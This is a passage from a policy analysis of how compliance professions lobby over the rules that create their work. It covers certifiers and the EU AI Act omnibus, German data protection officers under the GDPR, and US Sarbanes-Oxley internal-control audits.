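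| Product laws in Section A | Left in place | Keep them all | Keep them all | Machinery moved out, and the Commission can limit duties for the rest |
| Designation of notified bodies | Single application where the product law provides for one | Treat it as an extension of existing approval | Clear and workable procedures | Single application on the same condition, but one designation covers several product laws |
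| Checks on certain systems built on general-purpose AI | Commission may use notified bodies | Make their role predictable | Clear rules on testing | Commission must use notified bodies |

BSI's paper matches the final law fairly closely, and almost exactly on dataset tests. But some of the results in the table are much less valuable to certifiers than they seem.

### Dataset tests

Tumour-detection software trained mostly on scans from one hospital might miss tumours in people who differ from that hospital's patients. Under the original AI Act, the notified body that checked such a medical device could examine its training and test data and run its own tests.

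The Commission's new wording left out the references to these powers. BSI warned that bias, data gaps and inappropriate uses of data might go undetected. It asked legislators to restore four references to Annex VII, the part of the Act that describes the checks, and the final law lists all four.

BSI may have exaggerated the danger. It said notified bodies would "no longer be allowed" to review or test datasets, but the Commission's version still made the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, part of the assessment. A notified body could presumably have asked about the data, but the company could more easily have refused because the body had no explicit right to see it.

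This is the clearest case of a certifier defending the text of a requirement, but it doesn't fit the lock-in claim very well. The requirement gives notified bodies paid work, but it also makes their checks harder and more informative. BSI also sells management-system audits, yet it asked to keep a duty that goes well beyond reading documents.

### Fixed dates

The Commission wanted the start of high-risk duties to depend on when standards or other support became available. If it had decided in January 2027 that the support was adequate, Larkfield, the imaginary maker of hiring software, would have had to comply six months later, in July. Without a decision, its duties would have started on 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties would have started 12 months after such a decision, and no later than 2 August 2028.

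BSI objected that standards are voluntary and their timing is uncertain, so they should not determine when a law applies. It added that delay would leave consumers exposed to risks for longer. BSI also said it was "already investing in AI expertise, procedures and technical capabilities" for the Act, and that prolonged uncertainty would discourage such investment and delay the availability of notified bodies.

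BSI told legislators that it had spent money on their framework and gave this as a reason to move ahead with it, which is unusually direct evidence for one step in the lock-in claim. However, BSI gave no amounts, and perhaps only part of the spending, such as the cost of writing procedures around Annex VII, is template-specific. The argument also has some merit for the public, because manufacturers will face long queues if few notified bodies are ready.

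BSI was less keen on a fixed deadline for itself. The Commission had proposed giving notified bodies already approved under product laws 18 months to apply for designation under the AI Act. BSI asked for more flexibility, warning that a deadline could lead to rushed applications. The request failed, and these bodies must apply by 28 January 2028.

Legislators set the duties to start on the two latest dates in the Commission's proposal. BSI got the certainty it wanted but lost any chance of an earlier start. TÜV-Verband didn't seem to mind the delay. *EU AI Act*, its press release on the full Parliament's vote, lists longer deadlines among the uncontroversial improvements. TÜV-Verband's members may have needed the time, or TÜV-Verband may have accepted that a delay was inevitable. Either way, certifiers had no common position on when their new work should begin.

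### The open letter and the industry federation

TÜV-Verband cared much more about sector exits. On 11 March 2026 it signed an open letter with eight other organisations. The *Offener Brief* (2026) urged politicians to keep one set of AI rules for all high-risk products. The other signatories included the certifier DEKRA and TÜV AI.Lab, a venture of the TÜV companies. But they also included AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how algorithms affect society, the Open Knowledge Foundation, The Future Society and the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University.

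TÜV-Verband later also named BSI as a signatory, although the copy in the lobby register doesn't list it. TIC Council, the international association of testing, inspection and certification companies, appears on neither list, so the letter isn't evidence that the whole industry took this position.

The letter argues that sector exits would create more bureaucracy, because legislators would have to write AI requirements into many separate laws, with different standards and timetables. It also points out that most existing product laws, such as those on toys and pressure equipment, contain no specific AI requirements. If legislators removed these products from the AI Act before updating the other laws, no specific AI requirements would apply to them in the meantime. The signatories preferred to simplify matters with guidance on how the AI Act and the product laws fit together.

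The letter hardly mentions testing and contains no request for more. BSI is more open in its paper about what certifiers could lose, warning that moves to Section B would reduce the role of notified bodies and harmonised standards.

The Federation of German Industries (BDI 2026) wanted nearly the opposite. It asked legislators to merge the two sections of Annex I and apply the more flexible Section B approach to every product. BDI argued that manufacturers already had product laws that worked, and that nobody knew how the delayed AI standards would fit with them. It also said that notified bodies for machinery, medical devices and cars were already at capacity, so extra AI checks could delay products. BDI still wanted requirements for AI, but introduced gradually through each product law.

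Both sides therefore claimed to be fighting bureaucracy, and both had a point. *Hannover Messe* (2026), TÜV-Verband's press release for an industrial trade fair, argued that a computer vision system poses the same AI-specific risks in a medical device as in a factory machine, so the same rules should apply. Some risks, such as poor training data, are indeed the same in both. But a camera that stops a robot arm must react in milliseconds, while software that reads scans can take a minute, and a product law may handle such differences better.

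Legislators compromised by keeping medical devices, toys and most other products in Section A and moving machinery to Section B. So TÜV-Verband's computer vision system will fall under the AI Act in a medical device and mostly under machinery law in a factory.

The requirements themselves should be similar. Under the European Union's final text, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management and serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the rules for other products. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. TÜV-Verband had warned that sector exits would leave a regulatory vacuum for five to ten years. Machinery should avoid such a gap if the Commission meets its deadline, although the history of the standards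 gives some reason for doubt.

The Commission could also weaken the victory on the remaining products. A new paragraph, Article 2(13), lets it limit many of the AI Act's requirements where a Section A product law protects people at least as well. It must decide by 2 August 2027 which requirements to limit and for which products.

### Arguments for keeping the old structure

In its press release on the committee vote, TÜV-Verband said that AI develops faster than legislators can update a long list of product laws, so letting sectors leave the framework would produce outdated rules. The certifiers' association was defending the existing framework with the usual worry about lock-in, that rules will fall behind the technology.

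The argument is only partly right. Changing one law is easier than changing ten, but the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems can only change through a full legislative process like the one that produced the omnibus. For machinery, the Commission can now write AI requirements itself, and they take effect unless Parliament or the member states object. The machinery rules have to stay consistent with the AI Act, but within that limit they may be easier to redesign than the rules TÜV-Verband was defending.

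After the deal in May, TÜV-Verband also complained about how legislators had reached it. Its managing director, Joachim Bühler, said that many interest groups had worked on the AI Act for years, and that politicians should not change its basic structure without a public debate. This comes closest to what critics of the compliance industry expect, because Bühler treated the effort that went into a framework as a reason not to change it. But his demand for transparency was reasonable, and he did not oppose every change. He said the important thing now was for the machinery law to provide equally strong protection, including rules on risk management, human oversight and robustness.

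### Getting approved

The Commission proposed a single application for notified bodies that need designation under both the AI Act and a product law. BSI liked the idea but noted that the single application would be available only if the product law provided for it, and the medical devices law, for example, did not.

BSI wanted authorities to treat approval under the AI Act as an extension of a certifier's existing approval. A body that had already proved its independence, for example, would only need to show that it understood AI. This would save time. It would also favour established certifiers such as BSI, because a new company that specialised in testing AI would still have to go through the whole procedure.

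But BSI opposed letting notified bodies avoid the new requirements by reusing old documents. It said that an auditor approved to assess medical devices had not necessarily shown any competence in AI. A firm that has already invested in AI expertise might well want its rivals to prove that they have it too, but the public would also benefit from that requirement.

The result was mixed. A body approved under several product laws now has to apply only once for designation under the AI Act, and that designation covers all of those laws. But legislators did not remove the catch, although BDI had also asked them to.

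BDI lost a related argument about the omnibus's codes for types of AI system, such as those that process text or images. Each notified body must specify which types it wants to assess. BDI called this needless complexity, while BSI accepted it. The Commission can add or remove codes without a new law, and one already covers emerging technologies such as AI agents, so the codes need not tie certifiers to today's technology.

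### General-purpose AI

The Commission's AI Office supervises certain AI systems when the same company, or corporate group, makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The proposal made the Commission responsible for assessing those that are high-risk and need a third-party check before sale, and provided that it "may entrust" the work to notified bodies. BSI wanted notified bodies to be a predictable part of the arrangement, with the AI Office concentrating on coordination and enforcement. In the final law, the Commission "shall entrust" the work to notified bodies.

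A one-word change gave notified bodies a guaranteed role, but probably a very small one. The rule covers systems but not general-purpose models, which remain the Commission's responsibility. It mostly excludes AI in Annex I products, and outside those products the Act currently gives notified bodies a role only for biometric systems. An example would be an emotion-recognition tool that a large developer built on its own model, and there may never be many of these.

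One useful feature of the arrangement is that, although the company pays the notified body directly, the Commission assigns the task and can take it away if the work is poor. Unlike Larkfield's certifier, the notified body would therefore have more reason to worry about the Commission's opinion than the client's. BSI had also asked for transparent criteria for choosing notified bodies, but the final law does not include any.

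The white paper *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, by TÜV-Verband and TÜV AI.Lab, calls for independent tests of frontier AI and a binding international safety framework. Both organisations are trying to enter a field where they have little business to protect. If they succeed, certifiers whose experience is in lifts and medical devices could acquire a stake in frontier safety frameworks.

### Changes that shrank the market

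The table lists only the issues certifiers chose to raise, which makes them look more successful than they were. Several changes not in the table will probably reduce demand for their work.

Legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. For example, AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient now counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger someone. Legislators also excluded products from the high-risk category if they need a third-party check only because of risks other than danger to people, such as radio interference. The Commission's proposal contained neither change.

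Under the European Union's final text, manufacturers also do not need a third-party assessment merely because their product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets them assess the product themselves, they can still do so, provided they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. The proposal already contained this option, but legislators added two sentences to make clear that the AI Act does not remove it. This could easily matter more to certifiers than the dataset tests, since they can only test a dataset if a manufacturer hires them.

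Certifiers could regain some of this work. If the standards are not ready by August 2028 and the Commission has not written specifications instead, manufacturers that would like to assess their own systems will have to hire a notified body.

### Did the lobbying change the law?

Each of the certifiers' successes has another plausible explanation.

The fixed dates are the easiest outcome to explain without certifiers' lobbying. BDI wanted them too, because it thought the Commission's mechanism made planning difficult. Once manufacturers and certifiers agreed, legislators had little reason to keep the mechanism. Neither side got everything it wanted. BDI had asked for a delay of 24 months and got 16 for systems such as Larkfield's and 12 for AI in products.

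The dataset tests look more like a success for BSI. The final law restores exactly the references BSI listed, but anyone who wanted the old powers back would have asked for the same references, which were in the original Act. The European Commission called its rewording a "technical correction" and did not explain why it had left the references out. It may have dropped them by accident, in which case BSI only had to point out the mistake, and a careful official might have noticed it anyway.

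On the product laws, the Commission's original proposal already favoured the certifiers' position. Parliament wanted exits that the proposal did not contain, and a compromise would have been likely even without the certifiers' lobbying. The approaching deadline also made it risky for any institution to hold out. Civil society groups, including AlgorithmWatch, also supported a single set of rules. AlgorithmWatch does not sell product tests, so its support suggests that people could favour a single set of rules on the merits. That support may have made the certifiers' case more persuasive, or it may have been persuasive by itself.

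The open letter's signatories asked for guidance on how the AI Act fits with product laws, and the final law requires the Commission to publish such guidance by 1 August 2027. This match is misleading as evidence of the letter's influence, because the Commission had already promised guidance on the subject in November 2025, almost four months before the letter.

The change from "may" to "shall" on general-purpose AI is harder to attribute to other lobbies, since few people outside the testing industry had an obvious reason to care about it. But the Commission estimated that its new tasks under the omnibus would require 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could reassign from other work, so officials or legislators could have concluded on their own that the AI Office would need help. BSI also argued this, and may have persuaded them because it was right. Pierson described this sort of influence,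 in which governments depend on skills that private groups control.

The certifiers' failures are more informative, because they show that certifiers had no veto. They fought hardest over the product laws and still lost on machinery. They also failed to get the catch removed from the single application, even with BDI's support. No other group seems to have had a veto either. BDI did not do especially well, since legislators refused to merge the two sections of Annex I, kept the codes it disliked, and kept the assessment of effects on fundamental rights that it wanted to abolish.

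### Text, mandate or role

Certifiers put most of their effort into defending the mandate. They wanted the AI Act to keep applying to as many products as possible, and BSI wanted it to apply on a definite date. The dispute over machinery suggests they had more at stake than the amount of work they would get. Notified bodies already check some machinery under other EU law and could continue to do so. But if one law covers medical devices, toys and machines, a certifier can develop one method for assessing AI and use it on all of them. Separate rules for each product would make that investment less valuable. This is an inference, since TÜV-Verband talked about protection and bureaucracy rather than its members' costs, but it fits BSI's statement about investing in the Act.

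BSI also tried to defend and extend its role. It wanted an easier route to approval for established notified bodies and a guaranteed part in assessing systems built on general-purpose AI. Governments could take over some of that work, and BSI argued against leaving the choice to the Commission.

There is much less evidence that certifiers were attached to the exact text of the requirements. BSI defended the dataset tests, but those tests are also a power of notified bodies. TÜV-Verband was willing to see requirements move to another law if they stayed equally strict. In its trade fair press release, it even called for the Act to go ahead on the basis of the Commission's proposal, which did not include the references to dataset tests. This is weak evidence, because a short statement about industrial policy would not have discussed Annex VII anyway, but keeping products inside the Act was clearly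 the higher priority.

On this evidence, certifiers meet three of the four tests for a constituency, at least in part. They are organised, one of them says it has invested in the Act, and they lobbied over its structure as well as its dates. The evidence does not show that they changed the result. Nor does it show that they blocked a better way of checking AI, because nobody in these negotiations proposed one that they opposed.

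Article 2(13) may provide a better test of certifiers' motives. By August 2027 the Commission has to determine where product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. Certifiers who mainly care about protection should accept limits on duplicate requirements when the evidence supports those limits. If they oppose every limit, even those that would leave people just as safe, they are more likely to be worried about losing work.

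## Case history: the privacy profession after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, is probably the closest case of a digital rule that built up a profession and then came under pressure. Thousands of people have worked under it since May 2018, many of them in posts that the law requires. By contrast, certifiers had earned little from the EU AI Act when they lobbied over it in 2026. Politicians in Brussels and Berlin have recently reopened both the GDPR and the German rules that supplement it.

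### The officer's post

A data protection officer advises an organisation on privacy law, monitors whether it complies and deals with the regulator. She can be an employee or an outside contractor. The organisation is not allowed to tell her how to do these tasks or dismiss her for doing them. She does not issue certificates, so her job is closer to an in-house adviser's than to a certification auditor's.

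Under the GDPR, public authorities must appoint a data protection officer. A company must appoint one only if its core activities involve regular, systematic, large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health records. The GDPR sets no minimum number of employees for this requirement.

German law goes further and requires a company to have a data protection officer once at least 20 people constantly work with automated processing of personal data, as explained in de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German privacy law blog. Companies of any size also need one if they do market research, pass on personal data as a business, or process data in a way that requires a data protection impact assessment.

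Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary maker of hiring software, has 12 employees in Germany. Its software ranks people, so it probably needs an impact assessment, and German law would then require it to appoint a data protection officer. Without the German rule, Larkfield would have to decide whether ranking applicants counts as large-scale, systematic monitoring, and a lawyer could probably argue either side.

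The job of data protection officer existed before the GDPR. *Berufsverband zum Regierungspapier* (2026), from the German association of data protection officers (BvD), dates the post to 1973 and says it was meant to give companies a qualified partner and keep the pressure of official inspections low. The GDPR spread the post to countries where it had been rare or voluntary, but in Germany it gave an existing profession a second legal basis.

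### From privacy to AI

The best-known figures on the profession's growth come from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body that sells training and exams. In 2016 it forecast that the GDPR would create a need for at least 75,000 data protection officers worldwide. In 2019 it estimated, by extrapolating from some national regulators' figures, that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer.

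The first figure counts officers and the second counts organisations, so the nearly sevenfold difference between them does not show how much larger the profession grew than expected. A contractor who serves 50 small companies appears 50 times in the second figure. Some of the registered officers held the job before 2018, especially in Germany, and others are managers who took on the title alongside their normal work. Still, the estimated half a million registrations within a year of the law taking effect suggest that a binding duty can create demand far faster than ISO/IEC 42001 has, since that standard has produced only a few hundred certificates.

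The GDPR requires data protection officers to have expert knowledge but doesn't specify a qualification. The IAPP's certificates therefore became valuable because employers recognised them, much as Larkfield's bank made an ISO certificate valuable by asking for it.

In 2024 the IAPP began offering an exam for AI governance professionals that draws on several frameworks, including the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk management framework. If these frameworks were redesigned, some of what people learned for the exam would go out of date, but passing it doesn't tie their careers to a single framework. The IAPP could also rewrite the exam and sell courses on the new rules.

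Privacy officers have some claim to this work. They already know how to trace where a company's data comes from, assess the effects on individuals and persuade engineers to write things down. BvD also sees AI as part of its field. Its chairman, Thomas Spaeing, said in autumn 2026 that companies and public authorities needed better help to develop and use AI in line with data protection law. The risk is that privacy officers will treat AI safety mainly as a matter of records and individual rights. Testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack would take quite different skills.

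This expansion makes the profession less dependent on any one law. If legislators cut back the GDPR, an officer with an AI certificate can do other work, so she should have less reason to oppose the change. BvD's behaviour in Germany suggests that this effect is weaker for an association organised around a particular post than for individuals.

### Germany tries to drop its extra duty

Germany had already narrowed its rule once, in 2019, when parliament raised the threshold from 10 people to 20. The later attempts went further:

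| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | A committee of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, proposes abolishing the national duty |
| February 2024 | The federal government's bill keeps the duty almost unchanged |
| 4 December 2025 | The chancellor and the heads of the state governments agree to abolish it and rely on the GDPR alone |
| July 2026 | The governing parties plan to "reduce" the number of officers in small and medium-sized companies |
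| 27 November 2026 | An interior ministry draft abolishes the duty from 1 January 2028 |

The first two entries come from *Gesetzentwurf zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, an article by the legal publisher Haufe. They show that the duty could survive a serious challenge, but not whether lobbying by officers saved it.

BvD has more than 2,000 members. Its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, *Novellierung BDSG mit Blick auf Datenschutzbeauftragte* (Lobbyregister, 2026), lists its aim as protecting the interests of data protection officers, especially in their appointment and status. The association also mentions the legal duty to appoint officers when it describes its mission in *Aufsichtsbehörden und steigende Beschwerden* (BvD, 2026).

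BvD responded to the December 2025 agreement within five days. In *Die Rolle der Datenschutzbeauftragten (DSB) stärken* (2025), it argued that companies would keep all their duties under the GDPR but lose the data protection officer, who knew how to meet them, and that directors would then have to pay lawyers for advice. It also predicted weaker security, because the officer is often the only expert on the subject in a small company.

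The association has a point about the duties, since De lege data lists many that would remain under the ministry's draft, including records of processing, impact assessments, breach reports and contracts with suppliers. The blog expects many companies to assume wrongly that they have no obligations if they don't need an officer. David Diehl, the official in charge of data protection law at the interior ministry, replied at BvD's autumn conference that the government did not consider officers dispensable and only wanted to let companies choose how to organise compliance. Mittelstand Cafe's *BvD*, which seems to come from the association itself, reports his remarks.

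BvD's argument about cost is less consistent. BvD says officers save companies money, but it also predicts that many smaller companies will drop their officers because of cost pressure. Both could be true if owners notice an officer's fee every month and underestimate the risk of a fine. But owners may have judged correctly that a small, low-risk business can manage without an officer. If the draft becomes law, the share of companies that voluntarily keep an officer after 2028 will give some indication of who was right.

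BvD was willing to give up parts of the rules, and asked legislators to cut duplicate documentation, notices and reports to the essentials. Officers do much of this paperwork, so BvD was offering to reduce its own members' workload. It would give up little if the law still required companies to employ those members, but the offer counts against the idea that compliance professionals will defend every requirement they have learned.

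BvD also wants exemptions to depend on risk rather than company size. Spaeing gave the example of a sports club that films its changing rooms, and said data protection must apply there in full, however small the club. The principle is sensible, and the impact-assessment trigger in German law follows it, but the ministry's draft would delete that trigger along with the threshold of 20 people. The GDPR's own triggers also depend on risk, but they require large-scale processing, so a small company with a risky product could escape them.

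The association's demand that any changes happen only across the EU is more open to suspicion. Uniform rules help companies that operate in several countries. But a German majority can abolish a German duty, whereas changing the GDPR requires a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Haufe's *Datenschutzreform der Koalition* gives the end of the decade as the earliest realistic date for a European agreement on exempting small companies from the GDPR. Leaving the question to the EU would therefore protect officers for years, even if they eventually lost.

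### What the draft would leave

The ministry put the change in a bill on administrative procedure, whose main new rule is that many permits would count as granted if the authority failed to decide within three months. De lege data criticizes the ministry's announcement of the bill for not mentioning data protection officers. The omission suggests that the government expected resistance, although it may just have been collecting unrelated cuts to bureaucracy in one bill.

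The draft would keep the officer's duty of confidentiality and her right to refuse to testify. Companies could still appoint an officer voluntarily, and would then have to follow all the GDPR's rules on the position. But the special German protection against dismissal would apply only where EU law requires an officer. An officer whose employer had to appoint her only because of the 20-person threshold would lose that protection on 1 January 2028, because the draft has no transitional rule. That loss is much more personal than a certification body's loss when it has to rewrite its forms.

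According to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*, the cabinet was due to adopt the bill on 2 December. dpa-AFX's overview of that day's decisions, *ROUNDUP/Behördenwirrwarr und Berichte*, does not list it. Parliament could still change the draft, so BvD has not yet lost, but it has gained little from a year of campaigning. The July plan, as Haufe describes it, was softer than the December 2025 agreement, because it proposed only to reduce the number of officers and kept exceptions for health data, biometric data and systematic profiling. The November draft again abolishes the national duty completely and leaves such cases to the GDPR.

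People other than officers also objected. *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, quotes Svea Windwehr of the digital policy association D64, who accused the coalition of dismantling a fundamental right. At BvD's conference, Michael Will, who heads Bavaria's regulator for private companies, suggested a compromise in which regulators could order a company to appoint an officer when they thought it necessary, for example after it broke the rules.

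Of the ideas in this dispute, Will's comes closest to a redesign. It would send officers where they are most useful and spare the sports clubs that behave well. It would also leave BvD's members with fewer guaranteed jobs, so we would learn more about the association's motives from its response to a formal proposal of this kind than from its opposition to simple abolition.

### Regulators defend their own role

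Public officials made the most explicit argument from past investment. In December 2026 the German cabinet approved plans to move supervision of businesses from 16 state regulators to the federal data protection commissioner. Businesses had wanted a change like this. dpa-AFX's *Datenschutz für Unternehmen* names the digital industry association Bitkom and AG Mittelstand, a group of business associations, among the loudest critics of the states' inconsistent practice.

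*Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* reports that the state regulators called the plans legally unsound and expensive. Tobias Keber, who heads the regulator in Baden-Württemberg, objected that the reform would make years of accumulated expertise obsolete and that the federal authority would then rebuild it in branch offices. A spokesman for the federal commissioner, whose office would take over the work, welcomed the plans and asked for enough money to carry them out.

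Keber may well be right about the waste. Estimates of how many extra staff the federal authority would need range from under 100 to nearly 500. But he made the same argument BSI made when it told legislators about its spending on the EU AI Act, even though he earns no fees. Replacing private AI auditors with public inspectors would therefore still leave people defending their role. As officials, the inspectors would also have direct access to ministers and could outlast several governments.

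### The data omnibus

The European dispute concerns the GDPR itself. The European Commission proposed the data omnibus and the AI omnibus on the same day, 19 November 2025, but legislators have moved much more slowly on the data omnibus. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times reported that month, in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, that talks with the European Parliament could not start until Parliament had a position too.

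The main dispute was over what counts as personal data. Suppose Larkfield replaces applicants' names with numbers, keeps the list that links them, and sends the file to a university. Only Larkfield can identify the applicants. The Commission wanted the test to be whether a given organisation could reasonably identify someone, so the file might be personal data for Larkfield but not for the university. It also wanted the power to specify when data with the names removed stops being personal for a given organisation (Clifford Chance, 2026).

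The definition of personal data matters to every officer because the GDPR doesn't apply to other data. A narrower definition would shrink the profession's work far more than a shorter form would. Yet regulators defended the old definition more prominently than officers did. In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB, which represents Europe's data protection regulators, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, strongly urged legislators to reject the change. They said it conflicted with the case law of the EU's highest court (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

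Advocacy groups took the same side. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, said legislators should not touch the definition "under any circumstances", although it could accept a few other amendments if legislators tightened them. The consumer organisation BEUC warned in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) against using simplification as a cover for deregulation. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Austrian group noyb, which often takes companies to court over privacy, called the regulators' opinion a major blow to the Commission's plans.

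These groups defend what individuals can demand from a company. They have no obvious stake in whether that company employs an officer, and could support abolishing the post if something else protected people better. BvD's position overlaps with theirs, since BvD (2025) said the EU must not sacrifice its level of protection. But BvD's *Medieninformation zur Bitkom-Studie* (2026) also supports practical simplifications that leave the GDPR's safeguards intact, and names the officer as an important part of making them work.

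BvD founded EFDPO, a federation of officers' associations, and can also act at European level through it. CEDPO, a confederation of similar associations, represents officers in Brussels too. Officers had less to oppose in the data omnibus than in the German plan, because the omnibus does not appear to change the GDPR's duty to appoint an officer.

The IAPP has far more members than BvD but behaves quite differently. It describes itself as policy-neutral, and its members include lawyers for technology companies as well as officers and regulators. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covered the October agreement for the IAPP as a news event. Neutrality keeps such a varied membership together and suits an organisation that can sell training on whatever rules legislators adopt. A large profession with a common certificate therefore does not automatically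 lobby for the rules that created it.

### What the member states kept

The member states kept the existing definition of personal data but added an article on data with the names removed. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same data could still be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This follows a ruling by the EU's highest court. So the file Larkfield sends to the university might still fall outside the GDPR, at least while the university has it.

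Both sides complained. noyb reads the new article as a disguised narrowing of the definition that would regularly exclude user IDs and IP addresses, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Sweden's main business federation made the opposite complaint, calling the agreement a step in completely the wrong direction in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. The defenders seem to have saved the definition's wording but only part of its scope.

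Other parts changed more clearly. Under the member states' text, companies would report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to put people at high risk, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72. The text drops the Commission's plan for browser settings that would replace many cookie pop-ups. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that each country would run its own website for reporting incidents instead of sharing a European one.

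The rights groups lost on AI. A new article would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop or run AI, so they would generally not need people's consent. In Cybernews' *EU AI data plan could open Europeans’ data to Big Tech*, Max Schrems, who chairs noyb, called this "the biggest gift that EU Member States have ever made to US Big Tech". He also threatened to go to court. The member states say they added safeguards.

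It is hard to credit officers with saving any of the parts that survived. Regulators and advocacy groups opposed the new definition more prominently than officers did, and the court's case law limited what legislators could safely do. National governments had their own reason to prefer national reporting sites. The changes to the breach rules should give officers less work, and there is little sign that officers fought them.

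### Differences from AI safety

The GDPR was binding from the start, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies appointed data protection officers because breaking the law could be ruinous. Of the three AI templates, only the EU AI Act works similarly, and it doesn't require companies to appoint an AI officer. ISO/IEC 42001 could lose its support without any vote if customers stopped asking for certificates. A voluntary AI standard would therefore probably create a weaker constituency than the GDPR did.

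The privacy case could also understate what AI auditors might achieve. Data protection officers are scattered across hundreds of thousands of organisations, often one to each, and many have other duties. By Mancur Olson's theory, they should be harder to organise than the handful of firms likely to audit frontier developers in Illinois. BvD's membership is tiny compared with the number of registered officers, which fits the theory. But its campaign shows that a small association can still make its case within days and keep making it for a year.

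The dispute over the German duty is mostly about whether to repeal it. The government has not proposed a better way of checking companies for officers to accept or reject, and the one partial alternative, Will's, is a suggestion from a conference. BvD has clearly defended its members' role while also asking for lighter requirements. Its defence of the role is more worrying than reassuring for anyone who expects AI auditors to block a better safety test. However, its request for lighter requirements gives some reason to think that auditors might accept changes to what they check if they kept the job.

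The structure of the law may be the officers' strongest protection. Germany can abolish the duty it added but not the one in the GDPR, so officers at hospitals or large data brokers would keep their posts even if BvD closed. Similarly, a requirement in the EU AI Act will probably outlast a stricter national rule or a customer's purchasing policy, whether or not anyone lobbies for it. Legislators who are unsure about a method of checking AI would therefore do better to first put it in guidance or a national rule, which would be easier to reverse.

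## Case histories: auditors, tax preparers and sustainability assurers

Germany's privacy officers don't yet know whether parliament will abolish many of their posts. Four other disputes are further along. American accountants have lost part of their market for auditing companies' internal controls, and American tax-software firms have outlasted a free government rival. The EU has exempted most companies from sustainability reporting rules that auditors and consultants had been preparing for. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator changed who chooses and pays environmental auditors after an experiment showed that many of their reports were false.

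### The audit of internal controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a public company to assess its controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that whoever approves a payment cannot also record it. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion on them.

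Accountants' income from section 404(b) is hard to measure, because companies pay one fee for the whole audit. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that when companies grew too large for an exemption, their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the first year. The sample of 96 companies does not represent the whole market. Still, the estimate suggests that section 404(b) gives accounting firms valuable extra income but is not the basis of their business, since exempt clients still need an ordinary audit.

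The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Brundage and colleagues want to imitate for frontier AI, adopted a standard for these audits in 2004. In 2007 it replaced that standard with one that dropped procedures it considered unnecessary. Auditors charge for procedures, so the change threatened their fees, but they kept the same clients and the same role. The board needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, but not from auditors. By 2013, costs had fallen for companies of all sizes, according to the GAO, although auditors would have become faster with practice anyway.

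Politicians and the SEC also reduced the number of companies that have to buy the audit. Most of the limits depend on "public float", the value of the shares that public investors hold:

| Year | Who | Companies exempted |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress | Public float under $75 million |
| 2012 | Congress | Most newly listed "emerging growth" companies, for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Revenue under $100 million and public float under $700 million |
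| 2026 (proposed) | SEC | Public float under $2 billion, and all newly listed companies for five years |

The 2010 exemption took less business from accountants than it might seem. The SEC had repeatedly postponed the duty for the smallest companies, so accountants lost work they had expected rather than existing clients. The exemption was also one provision in a financial reform law of about 2,300 pages, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, and auditors had little hope of blocking the whole law over it.

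A year later, Stephen Fincher, a Republican congressman, proposed raising the $75 million limit to $500 million. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, opposed him with a powerful ally, the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders. They said that all investors should receive equal protection (Hamilton (2011)). The limit stayed at $75 million, but in 2012 Congress exempted emerging growth companies, which today can have annual revenue of up to $1.235 billion. This exempted many companies above the limit.

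Investors' support for audit attestation did not stop the SEC from adopting a rule that narrowed the requirement in 2020 either. *SEC Poised to Expand Audit Attestation Exemption*, a note by the accounting firm Weaver, reported that several large investor groups opposed the rule, which was to exempt more than 500 additional companies.

The SEC's latest proposal, from May 2026, would go much further. The Center for Audit Quality cites the SEC's estimate that it would exempt about 60% of the companies that now need the audit. About 81% of public companies would then be exempt, but they account for only 6.5% of total public float, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Accounting firms would therefore keep the largest clients, who presumably pay the largest fees.

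The profession's reply was moderate. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the SEC on Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) supports simpler categories and lower costs, but opposes a five-year exemption for new companies of any size and asks for narrower reforms. The center's own advisory council of corporate audit committee members took a similar view. Georgiev (2026), a law professor and more independent critic, also wants a simpler system but doubts that Congress gave the SEC the power to exempt so many companies. The SEC could adopt the rule in the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*.

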